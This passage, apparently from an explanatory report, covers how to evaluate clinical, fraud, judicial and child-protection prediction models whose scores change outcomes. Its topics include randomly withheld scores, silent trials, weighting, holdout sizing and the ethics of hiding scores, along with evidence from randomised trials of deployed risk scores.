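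The team then ran the monitor on past records of 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. They trained the model on data from January 2018 to May 2019 and started monitoring in December 2019. The alarm went off in late 2020, after the running total had been climbing since May. The pandemic had changed which patients had surgery and may have affected their health, and the anaesthesia department had also changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. The monitor detected a change but could not identify which of these caused it.

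In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Pirracchio and Xia (2023) compared six other designs, which combine three criteria with two sources of data, and found in simulations that some performed better than others. Methods that rely on untreated patients cannot work where doctors treat everyone the model flags. For such cases, Feng and colleagues mention the option of withholding recommendations from the doctors of some randomly chosen patients, when that is ethical.

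## What does withholding predictions at random measure?

Although Hospital A treats every patient it sees flagged, it can still check the 40% prediction by hiding a few scores from its doctors. The patients whose scores stay hidden are the holdout group, and the design has five steps:

1. The software scores every patient and stores the result, whether or not anyone will see it.
2. A random draw decides whether doctors see each patient's score, and the evaluator records the probability used in the draw.
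3. Doctors treat everyone as they think best, with the score if they have it and without it if they don't.
4. The evaluator waits until the period covered by the prediction is over.
5. The evaluator compares the hidden scores with those patients' outcomes, using calibration, the AUC and the Brier score.

If Hospital A hides 10% of its scores at random, the holdout group contains about 20 flagged patients and 80 others. The doctors treat none of them, just as before the hospital adopted the model, and on average 8 of the 20 and 4 of the 80 have the event, matching the predicted rates of 40% and 5%. The other 180 flagged patients get the treatment, and 36 of them, or 20%, have the event. Comparing flagged patients in the two groups therefore compares the risk without the score to the risk under deployment. Because the scores were hidden at random, the difference of 20 percentage points estimates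 the effect of showing doctors the scores.

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) stresses that patients who had a visible score but no treatment are not a substitute for a holdout group. Suppose doctors treat the sicker-looking half of the flagged patients, whose untreated risk is 60%, and leave the other half, whose risk is 20%. The untreated patients would then have an event rate of 20%, although the correct prediction for the whole flagged group was 40%. An evaluator could correct for this only by knowing what the doctors had noticed. A holdout group needs no such correction because it is chosen at random before any doctor has reacted to the score.

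### Hiding the score or randomising the treatment

A holdout group measures risk under usual care. If doctors were already treating some high-risk patients before the hospital adopted the model, the holdout group's event rate mixes treated and untreated risk. To separate the two, the hospital would have to randomise the treatment itself.

| Design | What chance decides | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
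| Holdout group | Whose score the staff see | Risk without the score |
| Randomised treatment | Who gets the treatment | Risk under each fixed treatment |
| Silent trial | Nothing, because the staff see no scores | Risk without the score, before launch |
| Random predictions | Which prediction the staff see | Whether predictions change outcomes |

The last row is the test by Gower-Winter and Krempl described earlier, in which staff receive made-up predictions. In a holdout design, staff receive either the real score or no score, so nobody has to mislead a doctor about a very sick patient.

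*Stageboost* (Singhal, Mandelbrod and colleagues, 2026) describes how the online marketplace eBay randomises the action, which here is the choice of a short message for a product page, such as "Last one available" or "Free shipping". For some page views, the site picks at random among the messages that qualify for the item. To grade a new model, the team uses only the views where the random message matched the model's choice. The purchase rate on those views, adjusted for which messages were eligible, estimates what the rate would be if the model chose the messages everywhere.

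The team doesn't grade its models by AUC, because the messages change the purchase rate by only about one in 10,000. A model could therefore predict purchases well and still keep choosing the worse message. The matching estimate is that the model eBay launched raises purchases by 0.144% compared with random messages, while its predecessor raises them by 0.109%. In a live test, the value of goods sold rose by 0.08%, plus or minus 0.28 percentage points, so even a very large experiment could not confirm an overall gain.

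### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the software scores real patients as they arrive, but their clinicians don't see the scores. The trial is like a holdout group that includes every patient and ends when the software launches.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. The model uses ultrasound images to predict which kidneys are obstructed and will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data. In a silent trial from August to December 2020, its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance, and it classified every kidney as obstructed.

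The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Once the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to about 0.85, and a retrained model reached 0.91 on a second set of new patients.

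Because no clinician had seen a prediction, the team could rule out feedback as the cause of the fall. That would have been much harder after launch, especially since the team counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery, and the model is meant to inform that decision. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for such trials. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write guidelines, would like hospitals to be required to run a silent trial before adopting any AI tool, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

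A silent trial can't show how doctors will respond to the scores or whether the model will still be accurate two years after launch. An evaluator needs a continuing holdout group to check later accuracy.

### When some scores are hidden more often than others

An evaluator may want to hide some kinds of score more often than others, for instance because there are few high scores. The hidden cases are then no longer a fair sample of all cases, but inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each observed case in proportion to one over its chance of being observed. Let Hᵢ be 1 if case i's score was hidden and 0 otherwise, and let eᵢ be the probability with which the evaluator hid it. For any measure that averages a quantity mᵢ over cases, such as the squared error in the Brier score,

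estimate = Σ (Hᵢ / eᵢ) × mᵢ / Σ (Hᵢ / eᵢ).

For the AUC, each pair of cases counts in proportion to the product of their two weights.

Suppose Hospital A hides half of the 200 high scores and a tenth of the 800 low ones. Its holdout group has 100 flagged patients with 40 events and 80 unflagged patients with 4 events. Without weights, the event rate is 44 out of 180, or 24%, and the AUC is 0.73. With a weight of 2 for each flagged patient and 10 for each unflagged patient, the rate is 120 out of 1,000, or 12%, and the AUC is 0.77, as in the full cohort. Weights aren't necessary for the event rate among flagged patients, because they all had the same chance of being in the holdout group.

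The payments company Stripe has used this method in fraud screening. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk by Manapat, describes software that blocks a payment if its fraud score is above a threshold, such as 50 out of 100. Nobody can find out whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. A year after training its first model, Stripe trained a new one in the same way on the same amount of data, and it did much worse, both in tests and in use. Manapat did not think fraudsters' new tactics could explain so large a drop. The old model had been blocking payments, so the new one had to learn from the payments that were left.

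Stripe's solution was to let a few suspect payments through at random. Because the software blocks payments automatically, ignoring a score means allowing the payment, so hiding the score and randomising the action amount to the same thing. Manapat illustrated the calculation with invented figures for a million payments, in which 5% of those above the threshold go through:

| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
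|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Payments allowed | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Frauds observed | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Weight of each observed payment | 1 | 20 |
| Estimated frauds | 10,000 | 80,000 |

The model's precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, is 4,000 out of 5,000, or 80%. Its recall, the share of all fraud that it flags, is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. An evaluator who left out the weights would calculate recall as 4,000 out of 14,000, or 29%.

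Letting fraud through costs money, so Manapat recommended concentrating releases where the model is least certain. Stripe releases payments just above the threshold more often than those with very high scores, and it records each payment's chance of release. The company can use the same released payments to estimate the precision and recall of any number of other models and thresholds, including ones it has never used, whereas an ordinary experiment compares only the models it runs.

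Very unequal release rates make the estimates unstable. If Stripe releases one in 10,000 of the payments with a score of 100, each one it releases has a weight of 10,000. One such payment would make up 83% of the total weight in a sample with 100 other released payments of weight 20. When Stripe first tracked precision and recall over a moving 90-day window, the figures jumped whenever a payment like this entered or left the window.

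The cases must also be independent. A fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row, so Manapat advised allowing or blocking all the attempts in a session together. Similarly, a hospital that scores a patient every hour should make one random draw per patient, not one per score, because doctors who didn't see the two o'clock score would still remember the one from one o'clock.

### How many scores must stay hidden?

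A 10% holdout group from the 1,000-patient cohort contains only 20 flagged patients. If 8 of them have the event, the observed rate is 40%, and its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 20) = 0.21,

or 21 percentage points either way. The hospital could not rule out a true rate of 20% or 60%. With 200 flagged patients in the holdout group, the margin would be about 7 points, but at the same 10% rate the hospital would need 10,000 patients to get them.

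The AUC is just as uncertain. With 12 events and 88 patients without the event, an estimate of 0.77 has a margin of about 0.14, so the hospital could not distinguish it from the 0.66 calculated from Hospital A's records after deployment. The hospital also could not be confident that showing the scores had helped, because it would be comparing 20 flagged patients with an event rate of 40% to 180 with a rate of 20%, and the margin on that 20-point difference is 22 points.

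Hiding half of the flagged patients' scores would reduce the margin of error on the difference to 12 points. But each patient whose high score is hidden stays at 40% risk instead of 20%, so on average this holdout group would have 20 more events than if doctors had seen the scores. A 10% holdout group would have only four more.

Low scores are easier to check. Hospital A's doctors don't treat unflagged patients in either group, so hiding these patients' scores does no harm, and outcomes are almost as informative when the scores are visible as when they are hidden. Stripe relies on the same reasoning when it gives every payment below the threshold a weight of 1. The reasoning fails if a low score also changes what people do, for example by reassuring a doctor who would otherwise have ordered a test.

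### The best size for a holdout group

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues choose the size of the holdout group to minimise total harm. Their main aim is to update a model. Retraining on patients whom doctors treated because of the old scores would make the new model underestimate those patients' risk, so they retrain only on the holdout group. A larger group gives everyone else a better model but leaves more people without a score.

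Let N be the total number of people and n the number in the holdout group. Each person without a score has an average cost k₁, such as the probability of the bad event. Each person with a score has an average cost k₂(n), which depends on how many cases the developers had for training. The total cost is

k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n).

The team proves that there is a single best n under four conditions:

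- The cost per person without a score does not depend on how many such people there are.
- More training data always makes the score more useful.
- A score trained on too few cases is worse than usual care, and one trained on enough cases is better.
- Each additional case improves the score by less than the one before.

If the part of k₂(n) due to errors in the score shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the best n grows roughly as the square root of N. A population four times as large then needs a holdout group only about twice as large, so the share of people without a score falls as the population grows.

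Their worked example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk but has slight risks of its own, so doctors give it only to some women. The team imagined a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year, a score updated every five years, and aspirin for the 10% of women at highest risk. The best holdout group was 10,271 of the roughly 400,000 pregnancies between updates (2.6%), with a 90% interval from 8,103 to 12,438. This estimate assumes that the cost falls with n according to a power law. A more flexible method put the best size at 13,313 (3.3%).

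The two holdout groups differ by about 3,000 women, but the expected number of pre-eclampsia cases over five years is almost the same, at 8,172 and 8,164. An evaluator therefore needs only a rough idea of the best size. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring on the large side, because the expected number of cases can rise much faster as the group shrinks below the best size than as it grows above it.

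The exact figures may be unreliable because the team didn't have the data behind the original score and used synthetic data made to resemble it. The published formula also appears to overstate the benefit of treatment. Aspirin reduces the risk by 37%, but the formula multiplies the treated women's risk by 0.37 instead of 0.63.

### Why the total cost grows as N to the power 2/3

The same paper also asks how costs grow when a hospital keeps updating its model as the true risks change. Here N is the number of cases per year, n is the size of the holdout group for each update, and δ is the time between updates in years. Cost now means the excess over what a perfectly accurate score would achieve. Leaving out constants, the yearly cost has three parts:

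- n/δ for people without a score, because each of the 1/δ updates needs a new holdout group
- N/n for errors from limited training data, because the average squared error shrinks as 1/n and affects about N people
- δN for changes in the true risk, because a score has longer to go out of date when updates are rare

If n grows as N^(1/3) and δ shrinks as N^(−1/3), each part of the excess cost grows as N^(2/3). With any other powers of N, at least one part grows faster. A population 1,000 times as large would therefore have about 100 times the excess cost. If the hospital never updated the model, or retrained it on the outcomes of patients with visible scores, the excess cost would be at least 1,000 times as large.

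Larger populations need more frequent updates to achieve the 2/3 rate. If the interval is fixed, the best holdout size grows as the square root of N, but the loss from outdated scores grows in proportion to N. Even so, the total loss approaches that of an imaginary hospital that could see outcomes under usual care without hiding any scores.

The proof assumes that the true risks and the mix of patients change gradually, that cases are independent and arrive at a steady rate, and that errors shrink as 1/n. If the model is too simple to capture the true risks, its errors never disappear, and the cost of the holdout strategy also grows in proportion to N. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues expect the holdout strategy to still have the lowest cost in that case.

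The most questionable assumption is that the excess loss is proportional to the squared difference between the score and the risk without the score. It implies that a perfect estimate of that risk leads to the best possible decisions. Critics such as Zezulka and Genin dispute this, because doctors also need to know what the treatment would achieve. The theorem shows how to keep estimating the risk without the score with little loss, but not that this risk is the right target for choosing treatments.

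### Is it ethical to hide a score?

Hiding scores keeps information from doctors that might help their patients, but Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* that every alternative also harms some patients. If the hospital never updates the model, its scores go out of date for everyone. If it retrains the model on treated patients, the new model underestimates the risk of those who most need treatment. Patients in the holdout group can still have any treatment, and their doctors assess them as they did before the model existed.

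Asking patients to volunteer for the holdout group would respect their choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, so a model trained on them could be less accurate for everyone else. Chislett and colleagues conclude that a representative holdout group requires random selection without individual consent. They acknowledge that this could damage trust, since patients who knew a score could be calculated would reasonably expect their doctor to have it.

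Doctors usually justify a randomised trial by equipoise, meaning real uncertainty about which option is better. Chislett and colleagues argue that this justification seldom works for a holdout group. If acting on the scores has proved better than usual care, there is no equipoise, and if it has proved no better, the hospital has no reason to use the model. They allow an exception when a model is new and nobody has established whether it works. The best time to start a holdout group is therefore at launch, because a hospital that already shows everyone's scores will find it harder to justify hiding some.

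Selecting individuals at random is also fair in one sense, because no group is more likely than another to go without scores. Hospitals could instead randomise whole clinics or districts, so that neighbours receive the same care. But patients' care might then depend on where they live, and a few districts may not represent the country.

The harm from withholding a score depends on the outcome it predicts. Chislett and colleagues think a holdout group could be defensible for SPARRA, a Scottish model that predicts emergency hospital admission within a year, because family doctors have time to notice a problem themselves and the score is a small part of what they consider. The Epic Sepsis Model rescores hospital patients every 15 minutes. Chislett and colleagues call a holdout group for this model a gross violation of research ethics, with or without consent, because the patients are too vulnerable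 to be asked for consent and a missed warning could kill them.

That objection assumes the sepsis warnings help. Kwong and colleagues cite the same model as an example of premature deployment, because an outside evaluation found its predictions poor. If a hospital doesn't know whether an alarm saves lives or distracts its staff, hiding the alarm is not clearly worse than showing it. A silent trial before launch would be a better way to check accuracy, because no patient would lose a warning that others were getting.

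Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that in some settings even one hidden score is unacceptable. Those hospitals have to live with a less accurate model.

### Staff who learn from the scores they see

A doctor who sees 90% of the scores may learn to recognise patients the model would flag, and treat similar patients in the holdout group. If Hospital A's doctors learned to spot half of them, the event rate among flagged patients in the holdout group would fall from 40% to 30%. The score would look too high, and the apparent benefit of showing it would shrink from 20 points to 10.

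Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that if the doctors keep what they have learned, usual care itself has changed, and the new 30% is the right number for the next model. This is reasonable for updating a model, but not for judging whether the hospital should have bought it, because the doctors learned from the model. To judge the purchase, the hospital needs some staff who never see any scores, so it has to randomise doctors, wards or clinics instead of patients.

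Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, analyse a different problem, which is that people may take scores less seriously if they see them for only some cases. In one of their models, a judge's chance of following a recommendation that differs from the judge's own view is b + a × (share of past cases with a visible score). With b = 0.3 and a = 0.4, a judge who sees half of the scores follows 50% of such recommendations, and a judge who sees them all follows 70%. If always following the recommendations would raise the detention rate by 20 percentage points, an experiment that shows the judge half of the scores would measure a 10-point increase, but full deployment would raise the rate by 14 points.

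In this model, the judge decides unscored cases as before, so the hidden cases still measure risk without the score. Only the visible cases are misleading, because they show risk under partial deployment. The error can also be in the opposite direction. If judges respond less as they see more high-risk warnings, hiding half of the scores makes the system look more effective than it would be at full scale.

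Raji and Liu's main example is an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which one judge saw a risk score only for even-numbered cases. The researchers who ran it had found no significant sign that scores in some cases affected decisions in others. Raji and Liu point out that the researchers' test reshuffled the order of the cases but kept the share with visible scores the same. It therefore couldn't detect an effect that depends on that share. When Raji and Liu used the data to simulate two judges, one with all the scores and one with none, the estimated effect of the scores on decisions changed by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. These figures depend on how the simulated judges were assumed to behave, and don't show that the real judge behaved that way.

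Randomising staff makes the estimates less precise, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. Suppose the 200 flagged patients in a holdout group come from ten wards of 20, and outcomes within a ward have a correlation of 0.05. The 200 patients are then about as informative as 103 independent patients, and the 7-point margin grows to between 9 and 10 points.

### Shared beds and budgets

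Hidden and visible cases may also compete for the same resources. Suppose a hospital has few monitored beds, and its doctors fill them with patients who have high visible scores. Patients in the holdout group who would have had a bed before the hospital adopted the model now don't get one, so they do worse than they would under usual care. The evaluator would then overestimate both the risk without the score and the benefit of showing it.

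*Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues, 2024) uses queueing theory to study this kind of crowding. One example is a Kenyan programme that contacts tuberculosis patients who stop confirming that they have taken their medicine. If the programme enrols more patients without hiring more staff, each patient waits longer for a call. Above a certain number of patients, the average benefit starts to shrink. As the number of patients grows, a trial's chance of detecting the benefit therefore rises at first and then falls.

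A hospital that enlarges its study to narrow the margin of error may therefore weaken the treatment it is studying. Boutilier and colleagues recommend planning staff and patient numbers together, and reporting how quickly patients received the service. If wards have their own beds and staff, randomising whole wards also keeps hidden and visible cases from competing for them.

A fixed budget causes a subtler error when an evaluator compares two ways of choosing whom to help. *Randomization Bias in Field Trials to Evaluate Targeting Methods* (Potash, 2017) considers a city that can inspect 100 homes for lead paint. An obvious design splits all the homes at random into two halves, ranks each half with a different method, and inspects the top 50 in each. But the top 50 in a half are not a random sample of the 100 homes that the same method would choose from the whole city. The half may contain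 only 45 of those 100, so inspectors would also visit five lower-ranked homes.

Potash proposes ranking every home by both methods first, setting aside the homes on both lists, and inspecting a random sample of the rest of each list. In a simulation based on about 30,000 Chicago children, the split design overestimated the predictive model's advantage over random inspections by 3%, and the sampling design had no bias. The error is small here, but avoiding it has no drawback, and Potash advised Chicago's health department to use the sampling design. A hospital with a fixed number of treatment places should likewise rank all its patients before it hides any scores.

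### Rare events and slow outcomes

According to Stripe's *How we built it*, about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, so a random sample of 10,000 payments would contain about ten frauds. Estimating the fraud rate to within a tenth of its value would require about 384,000 payments. Unequal release rates help because frauds are concentrated among payments with high scores. In Manapat's example, the 5,000 released payments are enough to estimate precision to within about one percentage point.

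A hospital can also hide high scores more often than low ones, but the high scores matter most to patients. Stripe can put a price on each fraud it lets through and set a monthly budget, but a hospital predicting a rare and deadly complication can't do that, and may have to pool its holdout group with those of other hospitals.

Slow outcomes cause a different problem. Cardholders may need weeks to notice and dispute a fraudulent payment, so Stripe leaves out the latest 60 days when it trains and tests a model. SPARRA's developers would have to wait a year for outcomes, and QRISK3's developers would have to wait ten. By then, treatments and patients would have changed. Few doctors would keep a patient's heart risk hidden for a decade.

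An evaluator can use an earlier outcome instead. *AI as an intervention* suggests this for silent trials if the early outcome correlates with the one that matters. For example, blood pressure after one year might stand in for heart attacks over ten years. But a drug can lower blood pressure without preventing as many heart attacks as expected, so an accurate prediction of the early outcome doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction of the later one.

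## What have randomised trials of deployed predictions found?

Courts, child protection agencies and schools have tested predictions by showing them to some decision-makers but not to others. In most of these trials, the predictions changed decisions slightly and had little or no measurable effect on outcomes. A child protection trial in Colorado is more encouraging, although its main result is only just statistically significant.

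### A risk score for judges

When police in Dane County, Wisconsin, arrest someone, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to rate, from 1 to 6, the risk that the person will miss a court date and the risk that they will commit a new crime. It also flags some people as more likely to commit a violent crime. Local rules turn these ratings into a recommendation.

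The judge saw the PSA only for even-numbered cases, as mentioned earlier, but clerks calculated it for every case, as Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. The trial enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The first year's data cover 1,891 people:

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| People | 943 | 948 |
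| Released on a signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| Committed a new crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| Committed a new violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Chance could easily produce all of these differences, but the judge did pay some attention to the scores. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found that the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases with the score and 69.9% without it, a difference of 5.6 points with a standard error of 2.0 points. The overall share of signature bonds hardly changed because the judge required bail from some people and dropped it for others.

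*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results, which are similar. Among people rated 5 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the score was visible and 58% when it was hidden. But across all scores, 28% of people whose scores were visible committed a new crime, compared with 27% of those whose scores were hidden. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't differ significantly either.

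These results don't rule out a small effect. According to Ben-Michael and colleagues, the first-year data cover around 40% of the enrolled cases, which implies about 4,700 in total. With 4,700 cases, the one-point difference in new crime has a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely reasons for the lack of effect: the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, and cash bail did little to change behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave after release on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If that is right, moving 13% of a group from signature bonds to bail would reduce misbehaviour by about 0.65 percentage points (0.13 × 0.05). Even a perfect risk score could achieve little through such a weak intervention. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in criminal courts, similarly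 concludes that decision aids have so far had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Counting the judge's mistakes

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether the scores made the judge's decisions more accurate. They count a signature bond as a mistake if the person then misses court, and cash bail as a mistake if the person would have returned without it. The second kind of mistake can't be observed, because nobody knows what people given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. The researchers can still estimate how much the scores changed the number of these mistakes, because the trial was randomised.

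On average, both groups contain the same share of people who would return to court on a signature bond. With the score hidden, 487 of 943 people (51.6%) received a signature bond and returned, compared with 484 of 948 (51.1%) with the score visible. The gap is 0.6 percentage points before rounding, so the share who received cash bail they didn't need must have been 0.6 points higher with the score visible. The share who received a signature bond and missed court was also 0.2 points higher. In total, mistakes were 0.8 points more common with the score visible.

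The margin of error on this simple estimate is about 7 points, so the score may have raised or lowered the judge's accuracy. Ben-Michael and colleagues also adjusted for differences between cases and found no significant change in accuracy for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes.

They acknowledge a weakness in their definition of a mistake. It counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would miss court on a signature bond, even if that person would miss it on cash bail too. If bail deters as few people from missing court as Griffin and colleagues estimate, many of these "correct" decisions take away the person's money or freedom without getting them to court.

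### The child protection trial

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A model scores each child from 1 to 20 for the chance that the agency will remove the child from home within two years. A score of 20 means a 48% chance.

From November 2020 to March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned households to have their scores shown or hidden. A household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. The trial covered 4,681 children, and the teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

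The teams investigated about 30% of reports, and the scores didn't change that rate. Grimon and Mills measured harm with an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, such as injuries and avoidable emergencies. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores the teams could see (95% interval 0.001 to 0.099, p = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, but the interval runs from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. New reports and removals didn't change significantly, although the trial was too small to detect even a large effect on removals.

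Several details call for caution:

- Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index that combines them.
- The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans for experiments, lists many other outcomes over periods from one month to three years. With so many outcomes, a few results are likely to look significant by chance.
- In January 2025, Grimon and Mills reported that injuries fell by 29%. By February 2026, their estimate was 21%.

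Two other findings support a real effect. All six kinds of visit became less common, and when a fault hid scores that teams were meant to see, the children's outcomes resembled those in the hidden-score group. The trial is good evidence that the score may have protected children, but another agency would need to repeat it before anyone could be confident. Fitzpatrick and colleagues tested a similar tool elsewhere, but the pandemic disrupted their trial, and a family could switch groups when someone reported it again. They had too little data to detect effects on children's later outcomes.

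The score seems to have worked by helping teams choose better among children with similar scores. Surprisingly, teams that saw it did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Children they decided not to investigate went on to have fewer hospital visits related to harm, and investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they did visit, up from 6%. The teams also wrote more often in their notes about siblings, custody and changes over time. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, so they could focus more on the new allegation. They also estimate that automatically investigating the highest-scoring children would have worked less well than letting the teams decide.

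### Schools and hospitals

Schools use early-warning systems to identify students who may drop out, often from their attendance, behaviour and grades. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes a US Department of Education trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 students in three Midwestern states. The researchers randomly chose about half of the schools to adopt such a system. After a year, these schools had slightly less chronic absence, but no measurable change in suspensions or in the share of students with low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

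The larger trial was less precise than its number of students suggests, because outcomes tend to be similar within a school. With a within-school correlation of 0.05, 38,000 students in 73 schools provide about as much information as 1,400 independent students. The schools also had serious trouble implementing the systems, and one year is too short to measure graduation. The trial is therefore weak evidence that early warnings cannot work, but it shows that schools shouldn't expect quick gains just from adopting them.

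A longer trial at Georgia State University had a better result. Liu and colleagues report that a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points over six years. But the trial tested the whole programme, so the gain may have come from the advice as much as from the data used to target it.

Some of the evidence on hospital sepsis alarms comes from designs weaker than randomised trials. Liu and colleagues cite one alarm that led to more treatment and another that was followed by a fall in mortality. The fall was found in a before-and-after comparison, so better nursing or a change in patients could also explain it. They also note that the Epic Sepsis Model predicted poorly, missing 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. These figures don't show how many patients the alerts helped or harmed.

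Randomised trials of AI tools are becoming more common in medicine, as Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) note in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*. Trials that measure deaths, however, have to be very large. If an alarm reduced mortality from 5% to 4.5%, a trial would need about 28,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if it randomised whole wards.

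### The effect of a score and its accuracy

A trial of this kind estimates the effect of showing a score, not the score's accuracy. If Hospital A's doctors ignored the score, or the treatment did nothing, the trial would find no effect even though the score is perfectly calibrated.

A score with no predictive value can also improve outcomes. Suppose the software labelled 200 of the 1,000 patients high-risk at random, so their average risk was 12%. If the doctors treated them and halved that risk, using the score would prevent 12 of the 120 expected events in the trial, even though its AUC was 0.5.

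To measure accuracy as well, the evaluator needs stored scores for the cases where decision-makers didn't see them. Those cases can then serve as a holdout group.

The Colorado trial allows this because the software also stored the hidden scores. Grimon and Mills found that, in the hidden-score group, children with higher scores later had more harm-related hospital visits. Hospital records are a better test of the scores than removals alone because they measure harm more independently. The agency decides which children to remove, so a model could predict removals by learning the agency's habits. The finding supports the model's ranking of children, but it doesn't test whether 48% was the right probability for a score of 20.

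Dane County also has scores for every case, and the results there were worse. Griffin and colleagues found that the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly with the PSA rating. Their comparison covers people who spent at least one day out of jail before their case ended, whether or not their scores were hidden. Including both groups probably matters little, because seeing the scores changed decisions only slightly. A larger problem is that people who stayed in jail had no chance to miss a court date, so the comparison can't show how accurate their ratings were.

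The school trial compared schools that adopted an early-warning system with schools that did not. To check the system's accuracy where it had not influenced outcomes, evaluators would have to use old records to calculate scores for students at the schools without it. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the system identified the wrong students or identified the right ones but led to no useful help.

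### Does a trial of one model apply to the next?

Developers update models much more often than anyone can run a trial. An evaluator can still measure a new model's accuracy on the cases where the trial hid the old model's score, much as Stripe does with its released payments. This works only if the trial stored the information the new model needs and neither the people nor their usual care has changed much. The new model's effect is harder to estimate because nobody in the trial saw its predictions.

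The problem is simpler if the new model would make decisions on its own. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate the best and worst results it could have had in Dane County. If the model would have given a signature bond to someone who received one, the outcome is known. If the person received cash bail instead, the researchers allow for either outcome. Even with this uncertainty, they found that following the PSA automatically would lead to more unnecessary cash bail than leaving the decision to the judge. The same was true of following Llama 3, a language model that they gave the same facts about each person, although newer models might do better.

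This approach doesn't work if a person will see the new model's prediction and then decide, because the evaluator also has to know how that person would respond. One earlier method assumed that if two models make the same prediction about a patient, the patient's outcome will be the same. But doctors may ignore an alert from a model that flags everybody and act on the same alert from a more selective one. Zhang and colleagues therefore make weaker assumptions and calculate a range for the new model's effect instead of a single figure. They assume that:

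- A correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one would for the same person.
- People trust a model more if it is more accurate for similar cases. Its correct predictions therefore lead to outcomes at least as good as those of a less accurate model, and its incorrect predictions to outcomes at least as bad.
- One prediction, such as "no alert", is neutral, meaning that it has the same effect whichever model makes it. This assumption is optional, but it narrows the range.
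- Outcomes have a known minimum and maximum.

The method also works best when the evaluator knows the correct prediction for everyone in the old trial, and it requires that predictions don't change the correct answer.

Suppose 1,000 patients had chest X-rays in the control group of an old trial, where doctors had no model. A new model would raise an alert for 200 of them, and later tests showed that 100 of these had pneumonia. The assumptions limit how many patients could have recovered if doctors had seen the new model's alerts:

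| New model's prediction | Patients | Recovered without a model | Fewest with the new model | Most with the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alert | 100 | 70 | 70 | 100 |
| False alert | 100 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| No alert | 800 | 760 | 760 | 760 |
| Total | 1,000 | 920 | 830 | 950 |

A correct alert can't do worse than no alert, so at least 70 of the first group would recover. A false alert can't do better than no alert, so at most 90 of the second group would recover. The rest would fare as before because "no alert" is neutral. The new model's recovery rate is therefore between 83% and 95%. Without the first assumption, the range would be 76% to 96%.

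The actual rate of 92% lies inside the range, so the hospital still can't tell whether the new model would help. The range always includes the actual outcome if the only data come from patients treated without a model. To show a benefit, the hospital needs a trial in which an earlier model's alerts helped the same kinds of patients. If the earlier model had correctly flagged the same 100 patients with pneumonia and 85 had recovered, at least 85 should recover with a new model that is no less accurate for such patients.

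False alerts are harder to handle because doctors may trust them more if the new model is more accurate than the old one. A false alert could then do more harm than any in the old trial, so the method has to assume the worst possible outcome for patients who receive one. A better model can therefore have a wide range unless it raises very few false alerts.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in five simulations based on the Dane County data, with outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1. In one, lowering the alert threshold raised the share of people flagged from 28% to 80%. The method gave a range of 0.43 to 0.76, which included the true value of 0.73 and was less than half as wide as an earlier method's range. The range also included the true value in the other four simulations. But the researchers made up the rules for how judges responded to alerts, so these results don't show that the assumptions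 hold for real judges.

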